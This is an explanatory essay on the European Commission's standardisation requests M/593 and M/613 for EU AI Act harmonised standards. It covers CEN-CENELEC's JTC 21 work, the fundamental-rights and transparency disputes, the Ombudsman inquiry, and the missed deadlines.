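# What the European Commission's standardisation request M/593 demanded of EU AI Act standards

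## How a standardisation request works and why this one came before the law

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Many of its obligations fall on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk systems are those in categories that the Act subjects to requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

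The Act states those requirements in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to technical standards. On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two private standards bodies to start writing these standards. Such a decision is called a standardisation request, or in older usage a mandate. This one has the reference C(2023)3215, and catalogues such as iTeh Standards list it as *M/593*. In June 2025 the Commission repealed it and issued a second request, M/613, to fit the final law.

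### Who decides what

EU product law has followed the same plan since 1985. The legislator limits the law to "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to a September 2025 inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body. Political choices, such as how much machinery noise is too much, are supposed to stay with the legislator, while engineers decide how to measure the noise. The EU's machinery directive contains no noise limit as a condition of sale, and Part I of the Commission's *Vademecum on European Standardisation in support of Union Legislation and policies* (2015), its handbook on requests, notes that a voluntary standard cannot introduce one either.

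That line is harder to maintain for AI. In *Die Prüfungskompetenz der Europäischen Kommission bei der Veröffentlichung von harmonisierten Normen*, the German lawyer Jasper Tretow (2026) argues that the old worry about handing rule-making to private bodies becomes more pressing when setting standards means weighing economic freedoms against fundamental rights. This is why the wording of the request matters more here than it would for lawnmowers.

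The EU recognises three standards bodies: CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation), CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) and ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute). The AI requests went to CEN and CENELEC. Both work through national standards bodies, which send delegations and nominate experts. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the standards.

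The documents these bodies produce differ in legal weight, and the difference decides most of what follows. The definitions come from Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012):

- A European standard is a standard that one of the three bodies has adopted. Compliance is "not compulsory".
- A harmonised standard is a European standard that the body has adopted at the Commission's request "for the application of Union harmonisation legislation".
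- A European standardisation deliverable is any other technical specification from one of the three bodies, such as a technical report. It too is voluntary.

### From request to Official Journal

Article 10 of the same regulation sets out the procedure. The Commission first drafts a request, which must set requirements on content and a deadline. It normally announces its plans beforehand in an annual work programme, as it did for AI in the programme for 2022. It must consult the standards bodies, experts from the member states, and the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests.

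The draft then goes to a committee of member state representatives, who vote by qualified majority. If they approve it, the Commission must normally adopt it and may not change the text. The vote gives the request political backing that a letter from a Commission department would lack.

The standards bodies then have one month to accept or refuse the request. Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may make that decision, vote on new work items, or vote to adopt the finished standard. The amendment matters most at ETSI, where companies can be direct members.

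By accepting a request, the standardisation bodies commit to deliver what the Commission asked for by the agreed date. The regulation provides no specific sanctions for late or deficient work, but the Commission can refuse to recognise the standard. The bodies may also lose EU grants if they are late, since payment for drafting work depends on meeting the deadline in the request.

The standardisation bodies then draft the standards. Commission officials may attend as observers and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text. Seven officials had registered with JTC 21 by the time the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, including five from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

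When a standard is finished, the Commission and the standards bodies together assess whether it complies with the request. If a harmonised standard also satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it "without delay" in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Journal cites the standard but does not reprint it.

Lawyers disagree about how thorough the Commission's check must be. In a 2020 legal opinion for the German economics ministry, Dingemann and Kottmann describe a largely formal comparison of the standard with the request, with a closer look only where there are concrete signs of a defect. Part of their reasoning is that member states have no committee vote at this stage, which the legislator would have given them if it had wanted a full review of substance. Tretow replies that member states can lodge an objection at any time,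 so their absence from this one step proves little. Tretow thinks the Commission must examine substance as well as form, because the article makes publication depend on whether the standard meets the legal requirements.

Tretow's reading fits the text better, and for AI the Commission has committed to reviewing the standards' substance anyway. It told the Ombudsman that it would use its own experts to assess whether the standards guarantee the level of protection that the law demands. It also accepted that the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in James Elliott Construction had made it responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the process.

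Under Article 11, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, either before or after its reference is published in the Journal. The Commission must then decide whether to publish, restrict or withhold the reference. If it is already published, the choice is whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

### What publication gives a provider

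The process leads to one legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40(1) of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*), a high-risk system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards whose references are published in the Official Journal. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a provider that follows such a standard on logging gains a presumption about logging but not about human oversight.

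The presumption can be rebutted, but in practice it moves the burden of proof to public authorities. They must then disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*.

Following the standard remains voluntary even after publication. A provider that doesn't follow one, whether by choice or because none exists, must still comply with the Act and show for itself how it meets each requirement. Under Annex IV of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that has applied no harmonised standards must describe in detail, in its technical documentation, the solutions it chose instead. For some biometric systems, if no standards exist, Article 43 also requires the provider to use an outside assessor rather than assess the system itself.

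The only substitute for these standards is "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself and which carry the same presumption of conformity under *Article 41* of the AI Act. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The requests follow the articles of the Act that a standard could support:

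- Article 9: a risk management system.
- Article 10: the quality and governance of data.
- Article 11: technical documentation.
- Article 12: record-keeping through automatic logs.
- Article 13: transparency and information for those who use the system.
- Article 14: human oversight.
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17: the provider's quality management system.
- Article 43: conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider demonstrates compliance.

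Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements, which concern the AI system. Article 17 concerns the provider's organisation, and Article 43 the procedure for checking compliance. For high-risk systems, Article 40 as adopted in 2024 limits the presumption of conformity to the essential requirements. In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the Commission treats Article 17 as another provision for which a standard might give this presumption, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 40.

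### Why the Commission acted in May 2023

Standards take years to write, and the Commission wanted them finished before providers had to comply. It circulated a first draft request on 20 May 2022. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC’s position on the draft standardization request*, a newsletter item on the trade unions' comments, the Commission hoped at that point to have harmonised standards available when the Act began to apply, which it expected at the end of 2024 or the start of 2025. The adopted text gives the same reason. Recital 5 of the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the authentic German version of the decision, says that work on standards must begin to prepare the technical ground for implementing the Act.

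It is not unusual to start work on a request before a law is final. Part II of the European Commission's *Vademecum on European standardisation in support of Union legislation and policies* (2015), which instructs officials on drafting requests, acknowledges that an early start can save time. But before officials close their consultations, they need a "stable legislative text", meaning that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have already agreed on the content and only the formalities remain.

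The AI Act was far from that stage. Parliament did not adopt its negotiating position until June 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal only in December. Recital 17 of the 2023 request acknowledges that negotiations were still under way.

The Commission had a more cautious option. Its handbook suggests studies, workshops or other preliminary work when a law that will rely on harmonised standards is still under discussion. Such work does not need a formal request, but it also produces no standards, which may be why the Commission made a request anyway.

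The Commission based the request on existing Union policy. The title of the adopted decision describes the standards as supporting "Unionspolitik" (Union policy) on artificial intelligence and does not mention the Act. The regulation allows the Commission to request standards for policies as well as laws. In substance, though, the Commission was asking for standards for the proposed Act. The annexes could follow the proposal closely, and recital 5 makes clear that the standards should cover its technical areas.

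Because the AI Act did not yet exist in May 2023, the Commission could ask only for European standards and European standardisation deliverables. The European Commission's handbook states that where there is no legislation on a subject, the Commission "cannot ask for harmonised standards or standards having a specific legal effect". The definition in Article 2 leads to the same result, because a harmonised standard has to serve the application of harmonisation legislation. If JTC 21 had finished every document on time under that request alone, a provider that followed them would have had useful technical guidance but no presumption of conformity.

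Even without legal effect, such standards could have prevented a patchwork of national AI standards, because national standards bodies must adopt every European standard as a national one and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. But the work was valuable mainly because the Commission could use it later.

Lindsay Frost, who chaired ETSI's coordination group on AI, wrote about the first draft in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022). Frost said that the Commission did not yet expect harmonised standards, but that the work could contribute to them later. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (December 2022) envisaged an amendment to ask for harmonised standards once the Act was adopted. Recital 17 of the adopted request is vaguer. It foresees that future standardisation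 work will be necessary to support the Act's application, and CEN and CENELEC were to bear this in mind as they carried out the request.

Once the Act became law, the Commission had to issue requests covering all the essential requirements "without undue delay", under the second paragraph of Article 40, as it appears in activeMind.legal's *Article 40*. The Commission requested harmonised standards in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

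### What CEN and CENELEC had to do

The 2023 request has five short articles, and the first three contain the duties. In Article 1, the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to draft, by 30 April 2025, the documents listed in the first annex, which names ten areas, and to meet the requirements in the second annex.

Under Article 2 the two bodies had four months from notification to submit a draft work programme. Since the Commission normally notifies a decision within about two days, that meant late September 2023. The programme had to list every planned standard and deliverable, name the technical body responsible and set a timetable. It also had to describe how CEN and CENELEC would

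- help all relevant interests to take part effectively, including small and medium-sized firms and groups that represent social interests;
- ensure that the standards complied with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection;
- take account, where appropriate, of ETSI's existing work.

The two bodies had to report any change to the programme and give the Commission access to an overall project plan.

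Article 3 required CEN and CENELEC to report their progress to the Commission every six months. A draft of the first joint report was due ten months after notification, and the final report was due on the same day as the standards. Each report had to explain what they had done on the same three points: participation, compliance with EU law and ETSI's work. They also had to tell the Commission at once about any serious concern over the work or the deadline. According to Recital 10, the Commission wanted time to adjust the scope or the dates so that suitable specifications would still be ready for the future law.

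These duties to plan and inform let the Commission follow the work closely but gave it no power to take over the drafting if it went badly.

CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. Under Article 4, had they declined, the request could not have served as a basis for the standardisation work it described. According to the European Commission's handbook, standards bodies may turn down a request but cannot veto the legal framework behind it, and they remain free to write standards the Commission has not requested. JTC 21 could therefore have kept working on AI after a refusal in 2023, but without a Commission request behind that work. The Commission would not have received a work programme or six-monthly reports.

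## The ten areas in the 2023 request and what it asked for in each

Annex I of the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023) lists the ten areas. Annex II sets requirements, first for all ten and then for each one. Every entry asks for one or more European standards, other deliverables, or a mix, so the two standardisation bodies could choose the number and type of documents.

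The table lists the areas as the Commission worded them in 2023, before it revised them in 2025, and the article of the Act that each one supports.

| Area | Article | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | 9 | A continuous, repeated process throughout the system's life to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| 2. Data governance and quality | 10 | Procedures for managing data and correcting bias; quality criteria for training, validation and test datasets |
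| 3. Logging | 12 | Automatic records of events that make the system traceable throughout its life |
| 4. Transparency | 13 | Designs that help users understand the output; instructions on capabilities, limits and maintenance |
| 5. Human oversight | 14 | Measures that the provider builds in, where technically feasible, and measures for the user to carry out |
| 6. Accuracy | 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, broadly defined as the ability to do the intended task; a way to declare metrics and levels |
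| 7. Robustness | 15 | Specifications that consider errors, faults, inconsistencies and the system's interaction with its environment |
| 8. Cybersecurity | 15 | Organisational and technical defences against malicious third parties |
| 9. Quality management, including post-market monitoring | 17 | A management system that keeps the AI system in line with areas 2 to 8 |
| 10. Conformity assessment | 43 | Procedures for assessing AI systems and providers' quality management systems |

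Article 15 accounts for three of the ten entries. Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, has no entry at all.

### Where the demands are concrete

Robustness gets a single sentence in Annex II. Some other areas get a good deal more.

The Commission asked for procedures covering how data are generated, collected and prepared, and the design choices involved. The procedures also had to detect and correct bias and potential "proxy discrimination", which happens when a system disadvantages a group through data that stand in for a protected trait, as a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin. The Commission also wanted specifications for how representative, relevant, complete and correct datasets should be. The annex sets no threshold for any of these qualities. It leaves how closely the data for a recruitment system must resemble the applicants, for instance, to be set in the standard.

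Logs had to let people monitor the system's operation and help the provider with post-market monitoring (tracking how the system behaves after release). Instructions for use had to distinguish between what professional users and other users need and can understand, while still giving every user enough information to interpret the output and use it in a way that reduces risk.

The annex's only numerical threshold concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The oversight measures had to prevent the user from acting on the system's match until at least two people had checked and confirmed it.

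For cybersecurity, the annex names two kinds of attack specific to AI. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Adversarial examples are inputs crafted to make a trained model fail. The annex describes them as a way of manipulating the model, although the attacker changes only the input. CEN and CENELEC also had to make the standard cover attacks on the underlying computing infrastructure and take account of the requirements in a regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products, which, like the AI Act, was still a proposal.

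The entry on quality management lists seven areas that the provider's management system must maintain and leaves out risk management. Its heading includes post-market monitoring, but the text below does not cover it.

Conformity assessment standards had to cover assessment by the provider and assessment with an outside expert body. They also had to include criteria for judging whether the assessors were competent.

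### Conditions for all ten areas

Every document had to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art" to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The annex defines the state of the art as the technical capability that exists at a given time, is based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and counts as good practice. The last sentence of the definition is garbled in the German version, where it literally means that the state of the art does not necessarily imply that the latest research is still experimental. Judging by the English draft of December 2022, the Commission probably meant that standards need not follow research that is still experimental or immature.

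The standards were to be horizontal, meaning they would address risks common to all high-risk AI systems, including systems that keep learning after release. They could also contain vertical specifications for a particular use or sector, but the annex calls for these only in human oversight and accuracy, and only "where justified". According to the annex, a standard cannot always consider every intended purpose. At a minimum, each standard had to offer a range of technical options for providers to choose from for their own systems, with guidance on choosing where appropriate. This lets one document cover both exam grading and border control, but leaves much of the judgement to the provider.

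To keep the documents consistent, the request required all of them to use the same terminology, drawn as far as possible from international standards, and to reflect how the ten areas depend on one another. They had to fit with existing and future standards for particular sectors. Where an AI system was part of a product already covered by EU safety law, the documents had to let the provider combine the new risk and quality procedures with its existing ones. The annex also called for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable" criteria.

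CEN and CENELEC had to take account of international standards, but only where appropriate and without weakening the annex's requirements or the protection of EU values and fundamental rights. They also had to consider ETSI's work, especially on security and testing. They had to consider the costs for small and medium-sized firms, especially in quality management and conformity assessment, and gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection.

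### How the text changed between the drafts and adoption

CEN and CENELEC set up an ad hoc group to prepare a response to the first draft of the request, from May 2022. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), a member of the group, sent comments before the group's first meeting on 10 June. According to CEN-CENELEC, the group received so many comments that it scheduled three more meetings that month to resolve them. It planned to send the Commission consolidated feedback by the end of June.

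A second draft followed on 5 December 2022, with comments due by 3 January 2023. The text the Commission adopted in May is stricter than this draft in some places and looser in others.

Proxy discrimination is new in the adopted text. The European Commission's December draft mentioned bias and "any other relevant shortcomings in data", which might have covered proxy discrimination, but a drafting committee could have missed it. The rule on biometric matches also became stricter. The December draft required oversight measures only to "foresee the possibility" that users would wait for two people to confirm a match, while the May text required the measures to ensure that users did so. However, the draft required the two people to verify the match "separately", and the German text omits that word, so they could apparently verify it together.

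The Commission expanded the clause on expertise to include data protection as well as fundamental rights. It also moved the definition of accuracy and the passage on technical options from footnotes into the body of the annex. It removed the draft robustness entry's specific reference to feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

The wording on civil society became weaker. The draft required CEN and CENELEC to "ensure" the appropriate involvement of small firms and civil society organisations, and repeated this in its recitals, articles and annex. The adopted annex keeps the duty to gather expertise but no longer mentions involvement. The articles now cover that subject by requiring the two bodies to explain how they would help interested groups take part. This is a weaker duty because the bodies can more easily show that they helped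 people attend than that those people were involved.

The change for ETSI was more procedural. ActuIA, a French trade publication on AI, saw a "lesser role" for ETSI in the December draft, which the Commission had addressed to CEN and CENELEC alone. That draft required the two bodies to consult ETSI on a possible contribution and to provide an explanation in the work programme if they could not agree. The adopted annex gives ETSI's work a firmer place in the content of the standards by requiring them to take adequate account of it. It also requires CEN and CENELEC to establish suitable forms of cooperation, and adds testing and validation to the subjects concerned.

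Recital 13 of the draft required CEN and CENELEC to report "any undue interference" aimed at jeopardising the Commission's policy objectives, the public interest or the rights of persons with disabilities. The adopted decision drops this duty. It keeps the general duty to report serious concerns, which could cover interference, but only if CEN and CENELEC chose to treat interference as a serious concern.

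The decision keeps a statement that the public interest should have "a prominent role". Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, welcomed the statement on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties but asked how the Commission would check this. Shrishak noted that some participants in standards bodies have business models that may not serve the public interest.

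### Can standards bodies settle questions of fundamental rights?

EU product laws of this kind had previously protected health and safety. The AI Act adds fundamental rights, an addition that Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls unprecedented in such laws. Ho-Dac, a law professor who volunteers on France's AI standards committee, complains that neither the proposed Act nor the December draft explained how standards should relate to rights.

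The case against involving standards bodies is largely about legitimacy, and Tretow raises the same worry about private rule-making. The bodies work by consensus, without parliamentary debate, and according to Ho-Dac, large international companies dominate the work. They also charge for the finished text. If such a body decides what counts as acceptable discrimination, the legislator has in effect delegated a constitutional question. Ho-Dac adds that private organisations are often the first to say they lack the competence, probably because they would rather not deal with rights.

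Ho-Dac nevertheless thinks that standards should address rights. On this view, a standard gives developers methods for working out in advance which rights a system might affect and how to reduce the harm. It does not have to balance one right against another, and the law itself remains enforceable in court. EN 17529, a European standard on building data protection into products from the start, is a precedent that also began with a Commission request. But Ho-Dac notes that nobody expected the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal in support of the EU's data protection law. The precedent shows that standards bodies can write usefully about a right, but not that their text should carry a presumption of conformity.

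Bias is the hardest case to standardise. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that what counts as fair depends heavily on context and that even technical experts disagree about it. A standard could therefore easily be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. They also describe a dilemma, raised by other commentators too, in which standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the open moral questions themselves but may never find a consensus among interested parties, because the state of the art on bias is far from settled.

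That last point is a serious problem for the request, which tells CEN and CENELEC to follow accepted good practice when, on bias, there may be none. JTC 21's early output is consistent with this. By July 2025 it had approved a technical report on data governance and a technical specification on unwanted bias, the second taken from an international document. Neither is a full standard, and Davis and Schmidt find that both avoid the contested questions.

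Others want to keep standards away from rights altogether. Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard*, an essay on workers' rights, calls for "red lines" around standardisation, partly because standards on technology at work could compete with collective bargaining. But the Act counts harm to fundamental rights among the risks a provider must manage, so a risk management standard that left rights out would fail the first condition in Annex II.

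The Commission's request required expertise but did not specify who should supply it or how much weight it should carry. In 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) signed a memorandum of understanding with CEN and CENELEC to contribute its research and expertise to JTC 21. ETUC has also proposed additional guidance on reducing bias for prEN 18283, a draft standard on the subject, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

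### Who takes part, and who can see it

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the Commission was failing to ensure openness. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests.

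The European Commission pointed out in its February 2026 reply that all four EU-funded organisations it consults on requests follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC has chaired a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. Rights and equality groups such as 5Rights and Equinet also take part.

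The Commission pays modest sums to ANEC and ETUC, on average €1.37 million and €366,000 a year respectively, for work across all fields of standardisation, including AI. It acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. When the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked experts about JTC 21, most described the barriers to civil society participation as prohibitive, citing the time required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry. As one remedy, the institute explores widening the categories of organisation that qualify for EU funding and mandated participation.

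The Commission had some evidence against the charge of industry dominance. A questionnaire that the inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which the complainant wanted consultants to disclose, and a headcount doesn't show who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. Outsiders can't easily check the results, which are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the platform's member list shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

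The Commission defended a central role for industry because companies will be the main users of the standards and have much of the technical knowledge. For the same reason, it rejected the complainant's proposal to adopt the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to the conflict-of-interest rule but not to publishing affiliations, since company experts can disclose their employers and still participate.

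On disclosure, CEN and CENELEC cited their internal rules, under which working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating on the work. They also cited steps beyond their usual practice, including a website for JTC 21 and ETUC's inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Anyone may comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry before the final vote.

The legal argument concerns a judgment of March 2024, Public.Resource.Org, in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. It argued that drafts and minutes therefore fell outside the judgment, and that it had to withhold them to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not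 satisfied. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she observed that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Hers is the better reading, because a ruling on finished standards does not settle whether working papers must be disclosed.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission for taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewing the standards' substance and trying to involve civil society, but not for its transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome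 two days later. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to press standards bodies for more openness, and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission is free to decline.

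## How the 2025 request replaced the first, and what became of the deadlines

When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the 2023 request no longer matched it. The request was based on a proposal for the Act that Parliament and the Council had since rewritten, and the standards it requested could not give providers a presumption of conformity. The Commission had announced in its 2024 work programme that it would revise the request, and it finished doing so in June 2025.

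### An amendment that became a replacement

The European Commission first planned to amend its 2023 decision. Its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215 on a standardisation request* (2025), which it circulated on 14 January, would have kept that decision in force but changed "European standards" to "harmonised standards" throughout, moved the dates and replaced Annex II with a new one.

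By June the Commission had concluded that the changes were too extensive for that. On 23 June 2025 it adopted a decision that repeals the 2023 request and replaces it "in the interest of clarity". In recital 6, though, the Commission says that the scope of the standards should stay the same.

CEN and CENELEC still call the new request an amendment, writing of M/593 "and its Amendment M/613", and a catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *M/613*, carries the title "Amd 1 to M/593". The label is legally wrong because M/613 replaced M/593, but it describes the work fairly, since under the new decision the two bodies are to continue what they had begun and update their existing work programme. The error matters when a standard cites the request, because every harmonised standard written under M/613 must refer to the new decision, and a reference to M/593 alone would point to a decision no longer in force.

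The replacement also appears to contain a drafting error. If CEN and CENELEC had refused the new request, the old one was meant to continue, as the January draft correctly provides. Article 5 of the adopted text instead revives decision C(2019)4281 "in its version of 22 May 2023", the date of the 2023 request. This had no practical effect, because the two bodies went on working under the new request.

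Annex I keeps the ten areas but narrows the choice of documents. Under the 2023 request, CEN and CENELEC could cover any area with full standards, other deliverables or a mix. They must now produce at least one harmonised standard for each of the first nine areas, and may add other deliverables "if necessary". They can still choose one or the other only for conformity assessment. A technical specification on bias, such as the one JTC 21 had approved by July 2025, is therefore no longer enough for the data area.

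### What happened to the 2023 details

The 2023 annex had to describe what a future law would probably require. Once the law existed, a second description of its requirements could only conflict with it, and the Commission deleted most of its lists. In eight of the ten areas, the new Annex II requires little more than that the specifications "comprehensively cover all elements" of the matching article. The other two areas, accuracy and conformity assessment, still have some specific text.

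Many of the old request's details survive because the Act contains them. The two-person check on biometric matches is now in Article 14(5), which also restores the requirement that the two people verify the match separately. But the article allows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 15(5) covers data poisoning and adversarial examples. Feedback loops, which the Commission had cut from the robustness entry before adopting the 2023 request, return in Article 15(4). Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to include risk management and post-market monitoring, which the old entry on quality management omitted.

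The adopted annex also omits the 2023 request's call for criteria to judge whether the people assessing conformity were competent. The January draft still included it, and the recitals contain no explanation for the removal. The Act sets its own competence rules for outside assessment bodies, so the omission mainly affects assessments that providers carry out themselves. That is the normal route for most high-risk uses outside biometrics. The assessor's competence arguably matters most in these cases, since nobody else checks the work before the system goes on sale.

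The term "proxy discrimination" has also disappeared. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This should cover proxy discrimination, but drafting committees no longer have an explicit reminder to consider proxies such as postcodes.

The new annex is looser on vertical specifications. It allows them for particular sectors without limiting them to human oversight and accuracy, and it separately allows standards to address specific biometric systems. It also refers to special rules for vertical specifications in the sections on human oversight and accuracy, but the section on human oversight contains none.

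### How to write a harmonised standard

The larger change in Annex II is a set of drafting rules. Most of them are meant to show which legal requirements a standard covers, which the Commission must know before it can publish a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The examples below are hypothetical.

Each harmonised standard must have an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act. The standard must also separate the clauses a provider needs for compliance from those it doesn't need. For example, if a risk management standard included a chapter on protecting the company's reputation, a provider without the mapping might think that following that chapter counted towards Article 9.

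Annex Z must also state any gaps in a standard's coverage. For example, Article 12 requires additional log entries for remote biometric identification. If a logging standard left them out, Annex Z would have to note the omission, and the maker of a face recognition system would know that it had no presumption of conformity on that point. A gap can also leave a manufacturer paying for an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let manufacturers avoid one by applying harmonised standards, but for products containing high-risk AI, Article 43 allows this only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the essential requirements.

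A standard may not contradict the Act's definitions. If it defines a term differently without contradicting the Act, it must say so in its foreword and in Annex Z, and state that the Act's definition prevails. This matters for terms such as "risk", which the Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be the company's own. A provider using that definition could weigh harm to job applicants against its sales targets.

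A standard also cannot claim to cover a requirement just by referring to another standard that covers it. For example, a clause in a quality management standard that says only "manage cybersecurity in accordance with the cybersecurity standard" would not count as covering cybersecurity. If a standard cannot ensure compliance without a second one, it must say so clearly. Otherwise a provider could follow the first standard and wrongly believe it had met requirements that the standard only mentions.

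The Commission also wants CEN and CENELEC to avoid chains of references, in which one standard relies on a second that relies on a third. Where a chain is unavoidable, every reference in it must be clear and specific. Otherwise, a provider testing a medical system might follow a reference to a test method, find that the method depends on another document, and be unable to tell which edition of that document applies.

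Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, still has no area of its own. The new annex requires CEN and CENELEC to cover it fully in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. Without this requirement, a provider could follow a standard in every area and still have no guidance on the file it must show to the authorities.

The last rule, in recital 16, lets CEN and CENELEC base a harmonised standard on a text from ISO or IEC, the international standards bodies, only if the text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and obligations. An international standard written to help organisations pursue their own goals could not simply become the European standard for Article 9, which concerns harm to other people. A recital is weaker than an article, but Annex II separately forbids standards from contradicting the Act's purpose and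 scope. If a committee ignored the recital, its standard would therefore probably still fail the Commission's assessment.

### Who can read the finished standards

Between the January draft and the June text, the Commission also reworded the recital on the Public.Resource.Org judgment, in which the Court of Justice had favoured disclosing harmonised standards. Under the January draft, CEN and CENELEC would have recognised that "access to the standard(s) has to be granted" where EU rules on access to documents applied. Recital 23 of the adopted text says that the standards "may be subject to" access requests and then reports the Court's finding.

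The softer wording cannot weaken the judgment, but it removes an acknowledgement by the standards bodies, which charge for their texts. The request also doesn't require free publication, so a small firm or an affected person who doesn't want to pay must still ask the Commission for a copy.

### Three deadlines

The December 2022 draft set a deadline of 31 January 2025, which the request adopted in 2023 moved to 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC jointly reported "significant delays" to the Commission in September 2024, so the Commission's draft of January 2025 proposed a new deadline of 31 August 2025.

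The Commission then did not adopt the decision until 23 June, but kept the new deadline unchanged. The old deadline had passed nearly eight weeks earlier, and the new one was 69 days away. The other dates in the decision did not fit well with the new deadline. CEN and CENELEC had two months from notification to update their work programme, so they could submit the update about a week before the work was due. They also had to report every three months instead of every six. Counted from notification, the first quarterly report would have been due in late September, after the final report.

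Probably no one expected finished standards in all ten areas by 31 August 2025. The Commission set a more realistic expiry date for the request, moving it from 28 February 2026 to 28 February 2027, which left eighteen months after the deadline for late work.

Under Article 41 of the Act, a missed deadline is one of the grounds on which the Commission may write common specifications itself. The short deadline therefore made this option available early, though the Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use it.

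The adopted decision attributes the delay only to the complexity and novelty of the subject. The January draft was more specific, saying that the product safety approach was new to standards work on AI, and that nobody had previously developed detailed test methods, on the model of product safety law, for identifying and reducing risks to fundamental rights. Both explanations are plausible, particularly given the lack of agreed practice on bias. The Commission's timing must also have contributed, because JTC 21 worked for more than a year from a request based on a proposal for the Act, whose final text appeared only in July 2024.

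### The October 2025 shortcut

CEN and CENELEC missed the August deadline too. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted what they called an exceptional package, meant to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone can comment. If the enquiry vote was positive, the standard would go to publication without the formal vote that normally follows. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication.

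One objection is that this takes the drafting away from the working groups, where consumer, worker and small-business organisations had seats. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted those organisations, that the group's members were already involved, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The last point is the weakest, because comments made in the enquiry can only change the next version, not the one that providers will use first. For a small organisation that could not attend years of meetings, the enquiry was the main chance to influence the text. CEN and CENELEC described the measure as temporary, but a first edition that carries a presumption of conformity may shape practice for years.

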